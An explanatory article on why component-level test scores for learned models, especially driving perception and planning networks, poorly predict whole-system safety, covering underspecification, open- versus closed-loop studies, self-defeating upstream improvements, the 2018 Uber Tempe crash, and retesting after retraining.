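*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) made this problem widely known. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The held-out score measures average performance on one kind of data, and many different networks can achieve the same score. Training picks one of them partly by chance, through the random numbers that set the network's initial weights and the order of the examples.

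Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of a larger model called BiT. The copies of each model scored almost the same on held-out photographs, but their scores varied more on corrupted images. Networks that diagnosed eye disease from retinal photographs, and others that identified skin conditions, also differed under *stress tests*, which check performance on particular subgroups or under changed conditions.

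These results are consistent with the robustness scores above, where more accurate models also handled damage better. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* says that accuracy on familiar data typically correlates strongly with accuracy on unfamiliar data, though there are exceptions. Held-out accuracy may therefore help a developer predict which version will do better on unfamiliar data when the scores differ widely, but it helps little when they are nearly equal.

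Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) later examined individual predictions in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 networks on medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. The 50 networks in each group differed only in the random initial values of their last layer. In the main experiments, they could not statistically distinguish any network from the best in its group, with two exceptions. But the share of cases in which the diagnosis depended on the choice of network ranged from 1.2 per cent, in a group that classified blood cells, to 50 per cent, in a group that examined breast ultrasound images.

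The statistical ties are partly due to limited test data. In one ultrasound group, accuracy varied by as much as 16 per cent between networks, and a larger test set might have distinguished the good networks from the bad. The disagreement over individual patients is harder to dismiss. A hospital can make use of it by running several networks and referring cases to a doctor when they disagree, although this misses the cases that all the networks get wrong in the same way.

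Chance in training also makes it harder to show that a new version is better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a language model repeatedly, changing only the random seed. On a test of 1,000 items, sampling error was about ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add variation between training runs to the usual calculation of whether one method outperforms another. Suppose that each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs. Even with an unlimited test set, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, so one method would have to lead by about 2.3 points to support a claim of superiority at 95 per cent confidence. In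 their simulations with test sets of realistic size, the lead had to be more than 3 points. They estimated the variation from small medical datasets and expect it to be lower on larger ones.

Testing on more held-out images of the same kind cannot remove underspecification, because models that fit the existing data equally well may agree on all of them. Testers need inputs on which the models differ. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) defines the smallest stress test that can decide between two such models. For a pedestrian detector, someone still has to decide which conditions to vary.

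### Which premises of the compositional argument weaken

A learned component weakens several premises of the argument from component tests to the whole system.

| Premise | What changes for a learned detector |
|---|---|
| Every component has a specification that the proof can use | Labels give the right answer only for the images in the dataset |
| A component that passes its tests meets its specification | A pass supports a bound on the average error rate, at a stated confidence |
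| In a closed loop, the guarantee holds at every step | An error rate of 0.1 per cent allows errors at any step, including several in a row |
| The system sends the component only inputs that its assumption covers | Nobody can describe the suitable images as a range that an engineer could check |
| Any component that meets the same specification can replace the old one | A retrained detector with the same score may fail on different images |

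## Do component test scores predict failures of the whole system?

Component scores help developers compare versions of a learned component, but a good score is weak evidence that the assembled system will be safe. Researchers have studied the question mainly in driving simulators. They score models on stored images, let the same models drive, and check how well the scores predict driving performance. The result depends heavily on which score they use and which models they compare.

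### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

Ul Haq and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three neural networks from a competition that the online school Udacity ran in 2016. Each takes images from a dashboard camera and outputs a steering angle. The researchers described driving scenes by 32 attributes, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the car's speed, and generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of attribute values.

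For the open-loop test, the simulator's own autopilot drove the road and supplied a correct steering angle for each image. The score was the network's mean absolute error over the *n* images,

MAE = (|θ₁ − θ̂₁| + … + |θₙ − θ̂ₙ|) / *n*,

where θ is the correct angle and θ̂ is the network's. For the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car, and the score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane.

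The researchers counted a car as violating safety if it was about 1 metre or more off centre. A network failed the open-loop test if its average error was 2.5° or more. The researchers chose 2.5° because they calculated that an error of that size takes a car at 30 kilometres per hour 1 metre off centre in 2.7 seconds, which is a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time.

| Network | Violation, failed open-loop test | Violation, passed open-loop test | No violation, failed open-loop test | No violation, passed open-loop test |
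|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 | 40 | 1 | 13 |
| Chauffeur | 15 | 57 | 0 | 18 |
| Komanda | 23 | 53 | 1 | 13 |
| Total | 74 | 150 | 2 | 44 |

The two tests disagreed in 46 per cent of scenarios for Autumn, 63 per cent for Chauffeur and 60 per cent for Komanda. The rank correlation between steering error and distance from the centre was below 0.5 for every network. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the scenarios in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.)

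Nearly all the disagreements were violations that the open-loop test missed. Of the 224 violations, 150 happened in scenarios where the network had passed that test. Only 2 of the 76 open-loop failures occurred without a violation, and in both cases the road ended before the car could drift any further.

These networks drove badly. They had learned from a single real video, and many of the scenarios added rain, snow or fog. The car committed a violation in 83 per cent of all scenarios, 97 per cent of those where the network had failed the open-loop test, and 77 per cent of those where it had passed. Failing the test therefore reliably predicted a violation, but passing it reduced the risk only slightly. All three percentages would be different with a better network.

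Ul Haq and colleagues also ran more scenarios and used a rule-learning algorithm to look for conditions under which developers could skip the closed-loop test. If the two tests always agreed on straight roads, for example, developers would only need to simulate curved roads, at half an hour each. The best rule for agreement applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, and it was right 71 per cent of the time, give or take 10 points. The best rule for disagreement applied to Autumn on curved roads, where the tests disagreed in about 95 per cent of scenarios.

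The rules for the three networks had little in common, so a developer who switches to another network can't rely on the old rules. The two tests can also agree when the car is unsafe. One of Chauffeur's rules predicted agreement on curved roads because Chauffeur steers badly there in both tests.

### How small errors add up

In one scenario, the network's error was below 1° on every image, and the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. A short calculation shows how this can happen. If a car's direction is wrong by a constant angle, it moves sideways at

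sideways speed = forward speed × sin(error).

At 30 kilometres per hour, or 8.33 metres per second, an error of 2.5° gives a sideways speed of 0.36 metres per second. The car is 1 metre off centre after 2.75 seconds, close to the 2.7 seconds that Ul Haq and colleagues assumed. With an error of 1°, the car drifts that far in 6.9 seconds, after travelling 57 metres. At 20 images a second, the network has by then processed nearly 140 images, with an error well below the threshold on each. The real drift could be faster, because front wheels that stay turned by an extra degree keep changing the car's direction.

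The mean absolute error also does not show whether the car steers too far left or too far right. Suppose two networks both have a mean absolute error of 1°. One that is wrong by 1° to the left on one image and 1° to the right on the next will weave slightly and stay near the centre, while one that is always wrong by 1° to the left will leave the lane.

A network can still steer back if it handles images from off-centre positions well.

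### Inputs that the model itself changes

The steering networks learned by imitation, meaning they were trained to copy a human driver's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a model with a low error rate on an expert's recordings can still perform poorly. Once the model makes a mistake, it may face situations that the expert never got into, and its measured error rate does not apply there.

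Suppose that a task has *T* steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the model picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. An earlier theorem, which Ross and colleagues restate, limits the model's total cost:

model's cost ≤ expert's cost + *T*²ε.

The important part is the square, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives informally. The probability that the first mistake happens at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1). If the model never recovers, it loses the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. When ε is small, weighting each loss by its probability and summing over *t* gives roughly ε*T*²/2.

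For example, a model might make ten decisions a second with an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If its mistakes had no effect on later inputs, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong decisions in ten seconds and 0.2 in twenty. If it never recovered from its first mistake, and every later decision was also wrong, the averages would be 4.9 and 18.8. Doubling the length of the drive would then nearly quadruple the number of wrong decisions, although the open-loop score would be the same.

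This is a worst case, and most driving mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for tasks where one mistake adds at most *u* to the loss over the remaining steps if the expert takes over afterward. The extra loss is then at most *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. With *u* = 5, the model above would lose at most 0.5 steps over ten seconds and 1 step over twenty seconds. But ε here is the error rate in the situations that the model's own driving leads to, and a test on the expert's recordings does not measure that rate.

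Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger, that collects the missing data. The model drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation the model reached, and developers add these examples to the training set and retrain the model. Testers could build a more relevant open-loop test the same way, but they would have to let the model drive first.

### A replication with a model car

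Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the experiment in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They worked from its first version, reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), which used 50 scenarios and only two of the networks, Autumn and Chauffeur. The replication used new copies of both networks, trained to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track, either on a printed mat or in a simulator.

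Stocco and colleagues objected to two features of the original study's design. The autopilot that supplied the correct steering angles stayed in its lane, so the images from its drives differed from those the network saw while drifting off the road. The study also averaged the error over the whole drive, so a network that was wrong by 1° for 57 seconds and by 10° for the last 3 would pass with an average error of only 1.45°.

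They therefore measured the error only over the 3 seconds before the car left the road, using the images the network had received. To get a correct angle for each image, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used the human driver's steering angle for that image.

For each network and setting, the study compared 18 drives that ended off the road with 18 that did not. The researchers caused the failures by corrupting the camera images, for instance with noise, blur or fog. They also analysed the simulated drives with the original method.

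| Setting and method | Network | Failures that the open-loop test missed, of 18 | False alarms, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, average over whole drive | Autumn | 11 | 0 |
| Simulator, average over whole drive | Chauffeur | 9 | 0 |
| Simulator, last 3 seconds | Autumn | 2 | 0 |
| Simulator, last 3 seconds | Chauffeur | 0 | 0 |
| Model car, last 3 seconds | Autumn | 2 | 4 |
| Model car, last 3 seconds | Chauffeur | 0 | 5 |

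With the new method, the two levels of testing agreed in 94 and 100 per cent of simulated drives and in 83 and 86 per cent of drives with the model car. The original method missed 20 of the 36 simulated failures, much as it had in the original study. Large steering errors preceded most failures, but averaging had hidden them.

However, testers can identify the last 3 seconds before a failure only after the car has failed. The replication shows that they can trace most failures back to errors on individual images, but not that a developer with only a stored test set could have predicted those failures. The choice of drives probably also raised the agreement. Corrupted images can cause large, sudden errors, which are easier to detect than a steady drift of 1°, and the comparison drives had no corruption.

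Some of the false alarms had harmless causes. On one straight stretch, the human driver was still correcting the car's path after a bend, while Autumn steered straight ahead. Elsewhere, Autumn began a left turn a few images before the human did. Both differences counted as errors, although the car stayed on the track.

The replication did confirm another finding of the original study, that networks make similar steering errors on simulated and real images. This supports using simulated images in open-loop tests, but it is weaker evidence that simulated driving matches real driving. In an earlier experiment with the same type of car, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021, *Mind the Gap!*) could not statistically distinguish the steering angles in the simulator from those on the real track. The cars' paths still differed, and corrupted images caused failures more often on the real track.

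### Scores that match driving more closely

A low correlation between component scores and whole-system performance may result from how the component is scored. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction errors could drive very differently, but that choosing more suitable test data and a more suitable error measure made the scores much more informative.

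Their improved measures did less well on harder roads. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested two of them on 82 models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They compared each measure with the *driving score*, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. One measure, which sorts steering commands into left, straight and right and counts mismatches, had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score. The other, which counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

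Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times on the same image, with some of its neurons randomly switched off each time, and calculating how much the outputs varied. The weighting is meant to emphasize the few moments that matter, which an ordinary average barely reflects because recordings consist mostly of uneventful driving. A correlation of 0.69 still accounts for less than half of the variation in driving scores. The 82 models were also variants of one design, some deliberately weakened, so the result may not carry over to comparisons of unrelated models.

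All these models turn sensor data directly into driving commands or a planned path. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested a component more like the obstacle detector in an emergency brake. They put 16 object detectors, one at a time, into the same driving system and changed nothing else. The detectors came from eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end.

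The standard score for detectors is average precision, which rewards finding more objects with fewer false reports. It had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions, ignoring the sign. The nuScenes Detection Score, which also measures errors in position, size, direction and speed, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.91. Measures designed around the planner, the part that chooses the car's path, correlated less strongly than average precision.

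These correlations are strong, and the detection scores took about four minutes to compute, compared with three days of simulation per detector. But Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores on recordings of each detector's own closed-loop drives, so the scores already reflected any change in inputs that the detector's mistakes had caused. A developer who tests on stored images before the first drive has no such recordings. The study also used only one planner, and the simulator gave it exact information about its lane and the traffic lights.

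A correlation also reflects only the detectors' order and relative spacing, not how safe each one is. It would have been exactly the same if every detector had caused ten times as many collisions. A developer could use average precision to choose the best of the 16 detectors, but would need closed-loop tests to find out whether that detector was safe enough.

### Whole planners on two benchmarks

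Recent studies often compare complete planners, which take in sensor data and output a path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners that other researchers had tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

Wang and colleagues first looked at displacement error, the distance between the planner's path and the human driver's. A useful error measure should have a rank correlation with the driving score close to −1, since lower errors should go with better driving. They report −0.36 for seven planners, but the figures they list for those planners give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

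They then looked at NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that checks whether a path is safe instead of whether it matches the human's. The planner proposes a path for the next 4 seconds of a real recording, and NAVSIM calculates

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

The first two terms multiply the rest, so a collision can reduce the whole score to zero. Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score.

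| Planner | NAVSIM score (open loop) | Driving score (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The two benchmarks order 25 of the 28 possible pairs of planners the same way. In the other three, DriveSuprim beats SparseDriveV2 on NAVSIM but not in the closed loop, and SafeDrive beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on NAVSIM but scores lower than both in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful, because they also report that the scoring rules used for these results exclude speed violations from the driving score, and that SafeDrive had a higher progress rating than either Hydra-NeXt or VADv2.

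Eight planners are too few for a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, a rank correlation of 0.90 in a sample of eight is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98. For −0.36 in a sample of seven, the range is about −0.9 to 0.6, so displacement error could predict driving well or hardly at all. The two results also come from different sets of planners and different scoring rules. They suggest, but don't establish, that a score based on safety predicts driving better than one based on distance. Aich and colleagues found that, in CARLA, the NAVSIM score predicted driving less well than their own uncertainty-weighted measure and less well than it had in its developers' tests.

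Open-loop testing limits any such score in several ways. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that displacement error often penalises valid alternatives. If the human driver passed a parked van on the left, a planner that safely waits behind it has a large error. Recorded traffic also cannot react to the planner. When a planner cuts in front of another car, that car continues on its recorded path, whereas on the road it might brake or swerve. The survey recommends treating NAVSIM scores as "proxy evidence" and combining them with at least one closed-loop test.

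The choice of test scenes also matters. On nuScenes, a widely used set of real recordings, other researchers had found that a simple network matched the best displacement errors using only the car's own speed and acceleration. Most driving in that dataset is straightforward, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five planners on more varied scenes. AD-MLP had the largest displacement error and also drove worst, but VAD ranked first in the open-loop test and UniAD ranked first in the closed-loop test.

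All these comparisons treat the planner as a single unit, so they do not show how well a score for one part, such as its object detector, would predict the planner's driving.

### One design at many sizes

The most favourable evidence for open-loop scores comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of a single design, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters. The models receive a map, the state of the traffic lights and road users' recent positions, and predict how everyone will move. The open-loop score was the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what actually happened.

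For the closed-loop test, the researchers gave models from this series a little extra training to plan a path for one car along a given route. Each model then drove in 30-second simulations, making a new decision every tenth of a second. Some of the other road users followed recorded paths, and others could react.

Both the loss and the number of closed-loop failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computation in training. The number of failures followed the curve

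failures = *aC*^*b* + *K*,

where *C* is the amount of computation, *b* is negative, and *K* is the number of failures that would remain however much computation went into training. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

They suggest that earlier studies found weaker links because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective at once. They cite, among others, *Closing the Loop* (2025), which combined several traffic-prediction models with different planners to see whether more accurate predictions led to better driving. The models in Waymo's experiment differed almost only in scale. Wang and colleagues write that Waymo showed the relationship does not hold across designs, but Waymo tested only one design.

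A developer who trains larger versions of the same design on more data can therefore expect a lower loss to come with fewer failures. The result is less useful for choosing between two versions of the same size with nearly the same loss, because of underspecification.

The closed-loop results also depended partly on closed-loop tuning. A larger model might drive more or less assertively than a smaller one, so the researchers used closed-loop runs to adjust each model until all were about equally assertive. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got significantly further or significantly less far than the human driver had in the same scenario. The last two conditions measure resemblance to human driving, as does the loss, so part of the fall in failures may reflect closer imitation instead of fewer collisions.

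## Can improving one component make the system worse?

Yes, a component can do better on its own test and still make the system worse, because other parts may depend on how the old version behaved, including its mistakes. Across 16 detectors, higher average precision correlated with better driving, but replacing one detector with a higher-scoring one could still make the driving worse.

### A better detector behind an old threshold

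Suppose the obstacle detector in the emergency brake gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the controller brakes when the score reaches 0.7. With the old detector, a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead scores 0.75. A few dark shadows score 0.8, but the engineers accepted those false alarms to avoid missing vehicles.

The new detector never gives a shadow a score above 0.3. A vehicle 40 metres ahead scores 0.5, and the score rises by 0.03 with each image as the car gets closer. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 would separate vehicles from shadows without error. Average precision would be perfect, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

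But the threshold is still 0.7. At 20 metres per second and ten images a second, the new detector's score passes 0.7 seven images later than the old one's did, when the vehicle is 26 metres away. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it stops 1 metre from the vehicle and violates the 5-metre requirement. With the old detector, it stopped 15 metres away.

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 solves this problem. Some losses remain even after developers have readjusted everything that uses the new component's output.

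### Self-defeating improvements

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a *self-defeating improvement* for systems in which upstream models pass their outputs to downstream models. An improvement is self-defeating if developers replace an upstream model with one that does better on a fixed test, but at least one downstream model then does worse on its own fixed test, even after developers retrain that downstream model on the new outputs. The definition assumes that developers train the models separately, as they often must when different teams or companies own them.

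For one upstream and one downstream model, four quantities explain how this can happen:

- *L*₀ is the lowest loss that any system could achieve on the downstream task.
- *L*₁ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve with this upstream model's output.
- *L*₂ is the lowest loss that a downstream model of the chosen type could achieve with that output.
- *L*₃ is the loss of the downstream model that training actually produced.

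The system's avoidable loss is then

*L*₃ − *L*₀ = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁) + (*L*₃ − *L*₂).

If an upstream improvement raises the downstream loss, at least one of the three terms must have grown.

*L*₁ − *L*₀ is the *upstream error*. It grows when the new output contains less of the information the downstream model needs, usually because the upstream test measures the wrong thing or covers the wrong cases. For example, a model that learns to separate cats from dogs more cleanly may produce nearly the same output for every dog. A downstream model that identifies breeds from that output will then get worse.

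*L*₂ − *L*₁ is the *downstream approximation error*. It grows when the upstream model's output contains the needed information but the chosen type of downstream model cannot use it. In one illustration, the upstream model places each example on a plane, and the downstream model has to separate two classes with a straight line. Improving the upstream model makes the positions more accurate, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so a straight line now does worse.

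*L*₃ − *L*₂ is the *downstream estimation error*. It grows when a good downstream model exists but training does not find it. In another illustration, the update makes the boundary too complex to learn from the six training examples.

A system with two upstream models can also get worse when one of them improves. Suppose a car brakes only when a camera model and a radar model both report an obstacle, and both report every real one. On a test set, the camera model raises 10 false alarms and the radar model raises 10 different ones, so the car never brakes needlessly. A retrained camera model raises only 4 false alarms, but all 4 are among the radar model's 10, so the car now brakes needlessly four times. Retraining the part that combines the reports cannot help, because in those four cases it receives exactly what it would receive for a real obstacle. Wu and colleagues call this an increase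 in *upstream compatibility error*, meaning that the best radar model to pair with the old camera model is no longer the best one to pair with the new.

### Cars and pedestrians in stereo images

Wu and colleagues looked for the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. An upstream network estimates *disparity*, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the two images. A formula turns disparity into depth,

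depth = *C* / disparity,

where *C* depends on the cameras. Downstream networks then look for cars and pedestrians among the resulting 3D points.

Because distance is *C* divided by disparity, the same disparity error causes a larger distance error at long range. With *C* = 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If both estimates are one pixel too low, the near point appears at 10.3 metres and the far one at 44.4.

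The old disparity network was trained to minimise depth error, which favours accuracy at long range. The new one was trained to minimise disparity error, which the upstream test also measured, and it reduced the test error from 1.28 to 1.21. It was more accurate than the old network for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones. The researchers then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each network's output.

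| Detector | Training examples | Average precision, old disparity network | Average precision, new disparity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | All distances | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | All distances | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | All distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | All distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | Within 20 metres | 30.53 | 34.20 |
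| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | Within 20 metres | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Most cars in the dataset are fairly far away, where the new disparity network is less accurate, so Wu and colleagues attribute the worse results for cars to the network's errors. That doesn't explain the worse results for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new network is more accurate. But the training examples also included distant pedestrians, whose noisier points probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed these examples from training, the new network helped both designs.

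The losses for cars are only about one point and might be due to chance in training. The loss of nearly seven points for pedestrians with Point-RCNN is less likely to be due to chance. Even with the restricted training examples, Point-RCNN only returned to about its original score (34.20 compared with 34.42), so it gained nothing from the better disparity network.

### When the other parts stay the same

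Retraining everything downstream takes substantial resources, so developers often replace one model and leave the rest alone. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested this in the CARLA simulator. Their perception network passes a list of numbers to the networks that drive the car. They trained a second perception network on the same data, changing only its random initial values. The two networks mapped the road almost equally well, with overlap scores of 0.593 and 0.586 out of 1, but the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 when the second network replaced the first.

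Each perception network uses different numbers to represent the same road, and the driving networks had learned to use only one of these representations. Retraining the driving networks for the new perception network raised the score to 99.12. Using a small adapter instead, to convert the new numbers into the old form, raised it to 98.51.

In another test, the researchers also changed the car's sensors, and the score fell to 15.31. Retraining raised it to 97.56 in about 22 hours, while an adapter raised it to 91.19 in less than an hour. All the driving runs used the same manoeuvre, a right turn into dense traffic, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of driving.

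Better perception tends to help when the rest of the system is trained with it. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained three planners to form internal features like those of a large pre-trained vision model. All three improved, by 5.4 to 10.9 points on the second version of NAVSIM and by 2.7 to 6.4 points in a closed-loop simulator. The gain depended on how planners and vision models were paired, and for one planner it ranged from 6.6 to 12.1 points across different vision models.

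### Which component is to blame?

When a new detector and the controller's old threshold make a car stop too late, both teams can defend their work. The detector separates vehicles from shadows better than before, and the controller is unchanged and still passes all its tests. A contract requiring the detector to score any vehicle within 40 metres at 0.7 or higher would settle which component is at fault, but nobody wrote one because the engineers found the threshold by tuning the assembled system. Trying out repairs would not settle it either, since restoring the old detector and lowering the threshold would both work.

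In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied this difficulty in a system that captions images. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image. A language model, which does not receive the image, turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker picks one. The researchers wanted to know how much improving each component would help before anyone did the work. They paid people online to correct a component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had people judge the captions for 1,000 images.

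| Component whose output people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Correcting only the detector's words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1 per cent. Correcting only its words for objects raised the share to 69.1 per cent, a better result than correcting both. In one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Removing that word made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person.

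Another caption mentioned a blender that was not in the image. The detector had given the word a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence anyway. A better output from any of the three could have prevented the mistake. Nushi and colleagues therefore measure how much each correction would improve the system instead of assigning each component a share of the blame. The measurement is valid only while the other components stay the same. With a better language model, the same detector corrections might help much more. Similar difficulties arise when several language-model agents share a task.

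Newer pipelines show similar effects. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) examined chains of language-model calls in which one stage passes on incomplete information about a mathematics problem. One repair is to give a stage the original problem again. On one benchmark, giving it to the stage before the loss was worse than no repair for all seven models tested. Giving it to the stage after the loss worked better. In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025), using different models for different stages improved the first stage but not the share of designs that succeeded, and one later stage did worse than when any single model was used for every stage. These results conflict with the assumption in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) that a better model in one stage never makes another stage worse.

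### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

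The software classified each object and then predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and it treated an object of unknown type, labelled "other", as stationary. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
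|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
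| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had steadily classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. It located her repeatedly as she crossed the road but detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Other design choices then delayed the response. Uber's engineers had made the software hold back emergency braking for one second, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After that second, the maximum braking the design allowed, 7 metres per second squared, could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not permit hard braking only to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

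The car was a Volvo with Volvo's own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

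With a correct path prediction, Uber's software would have had enough time to stop the car. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. Even with the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. This version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. It also classified the pedestrian correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping her earlier positions helped.

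The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software.

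The NTSB's record supports the interpretation that the components were entangled and that an improvement to one of them led to the crash. The NTSB did not draw either conclusion itself. The path predictor needed stable classifications, and the classifier did not supply them. "Bicycle" was arguably a better label than "vehicle" for a woman pushing a bicycle, but switching to it 2.6 seconds before impact removed the history that could have shown her crossing the road.

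### What to test again after retraining

When developers rerun a component's tests after retraining it, they should compare individual cases as well as averages. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) makes this comparison for systems that search for relevant passages and then answer questions from them. In one collection, replacing a keyword search with a learned one raised the number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten results from 1,600 to 2,959. The learned search succeeded on 1,422 questions where the keyword search had failed, but it failed on 63 where the keyword search had succeeded.

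Perhaps few of these losses reach the user. A limited check used another collection and one model to write the answers. Of the questions for which the old search had worked, at most 0.51 per cent had both a lost passage and a newly wrong answer.

Sheng and Lu (2026) tested ways to predict which cases a language model will get worse at after an update, in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Their measures included the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best measure varied with the task and the update, so none is a safe basis for saving time by retesting only the cases predicted to get worse.

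How the parts depend on each other is a better guide. For a retrained obstacle detector, it suggests the following:

| Existing tests | After retraining the detector |
|---|---|
| The detector's own tests | Repeat, and list the cases that got worse |
| Tests of parts that use its output, such as a threshold or path predictor | Repeat with the new outputs, and retune if necessary |
| Tests of a radar model that works alongside it | Keep, but check again how often both models are wrong together |
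| Tests of the brakes alone | Keep, if the new braking commands stay within the range already tested |
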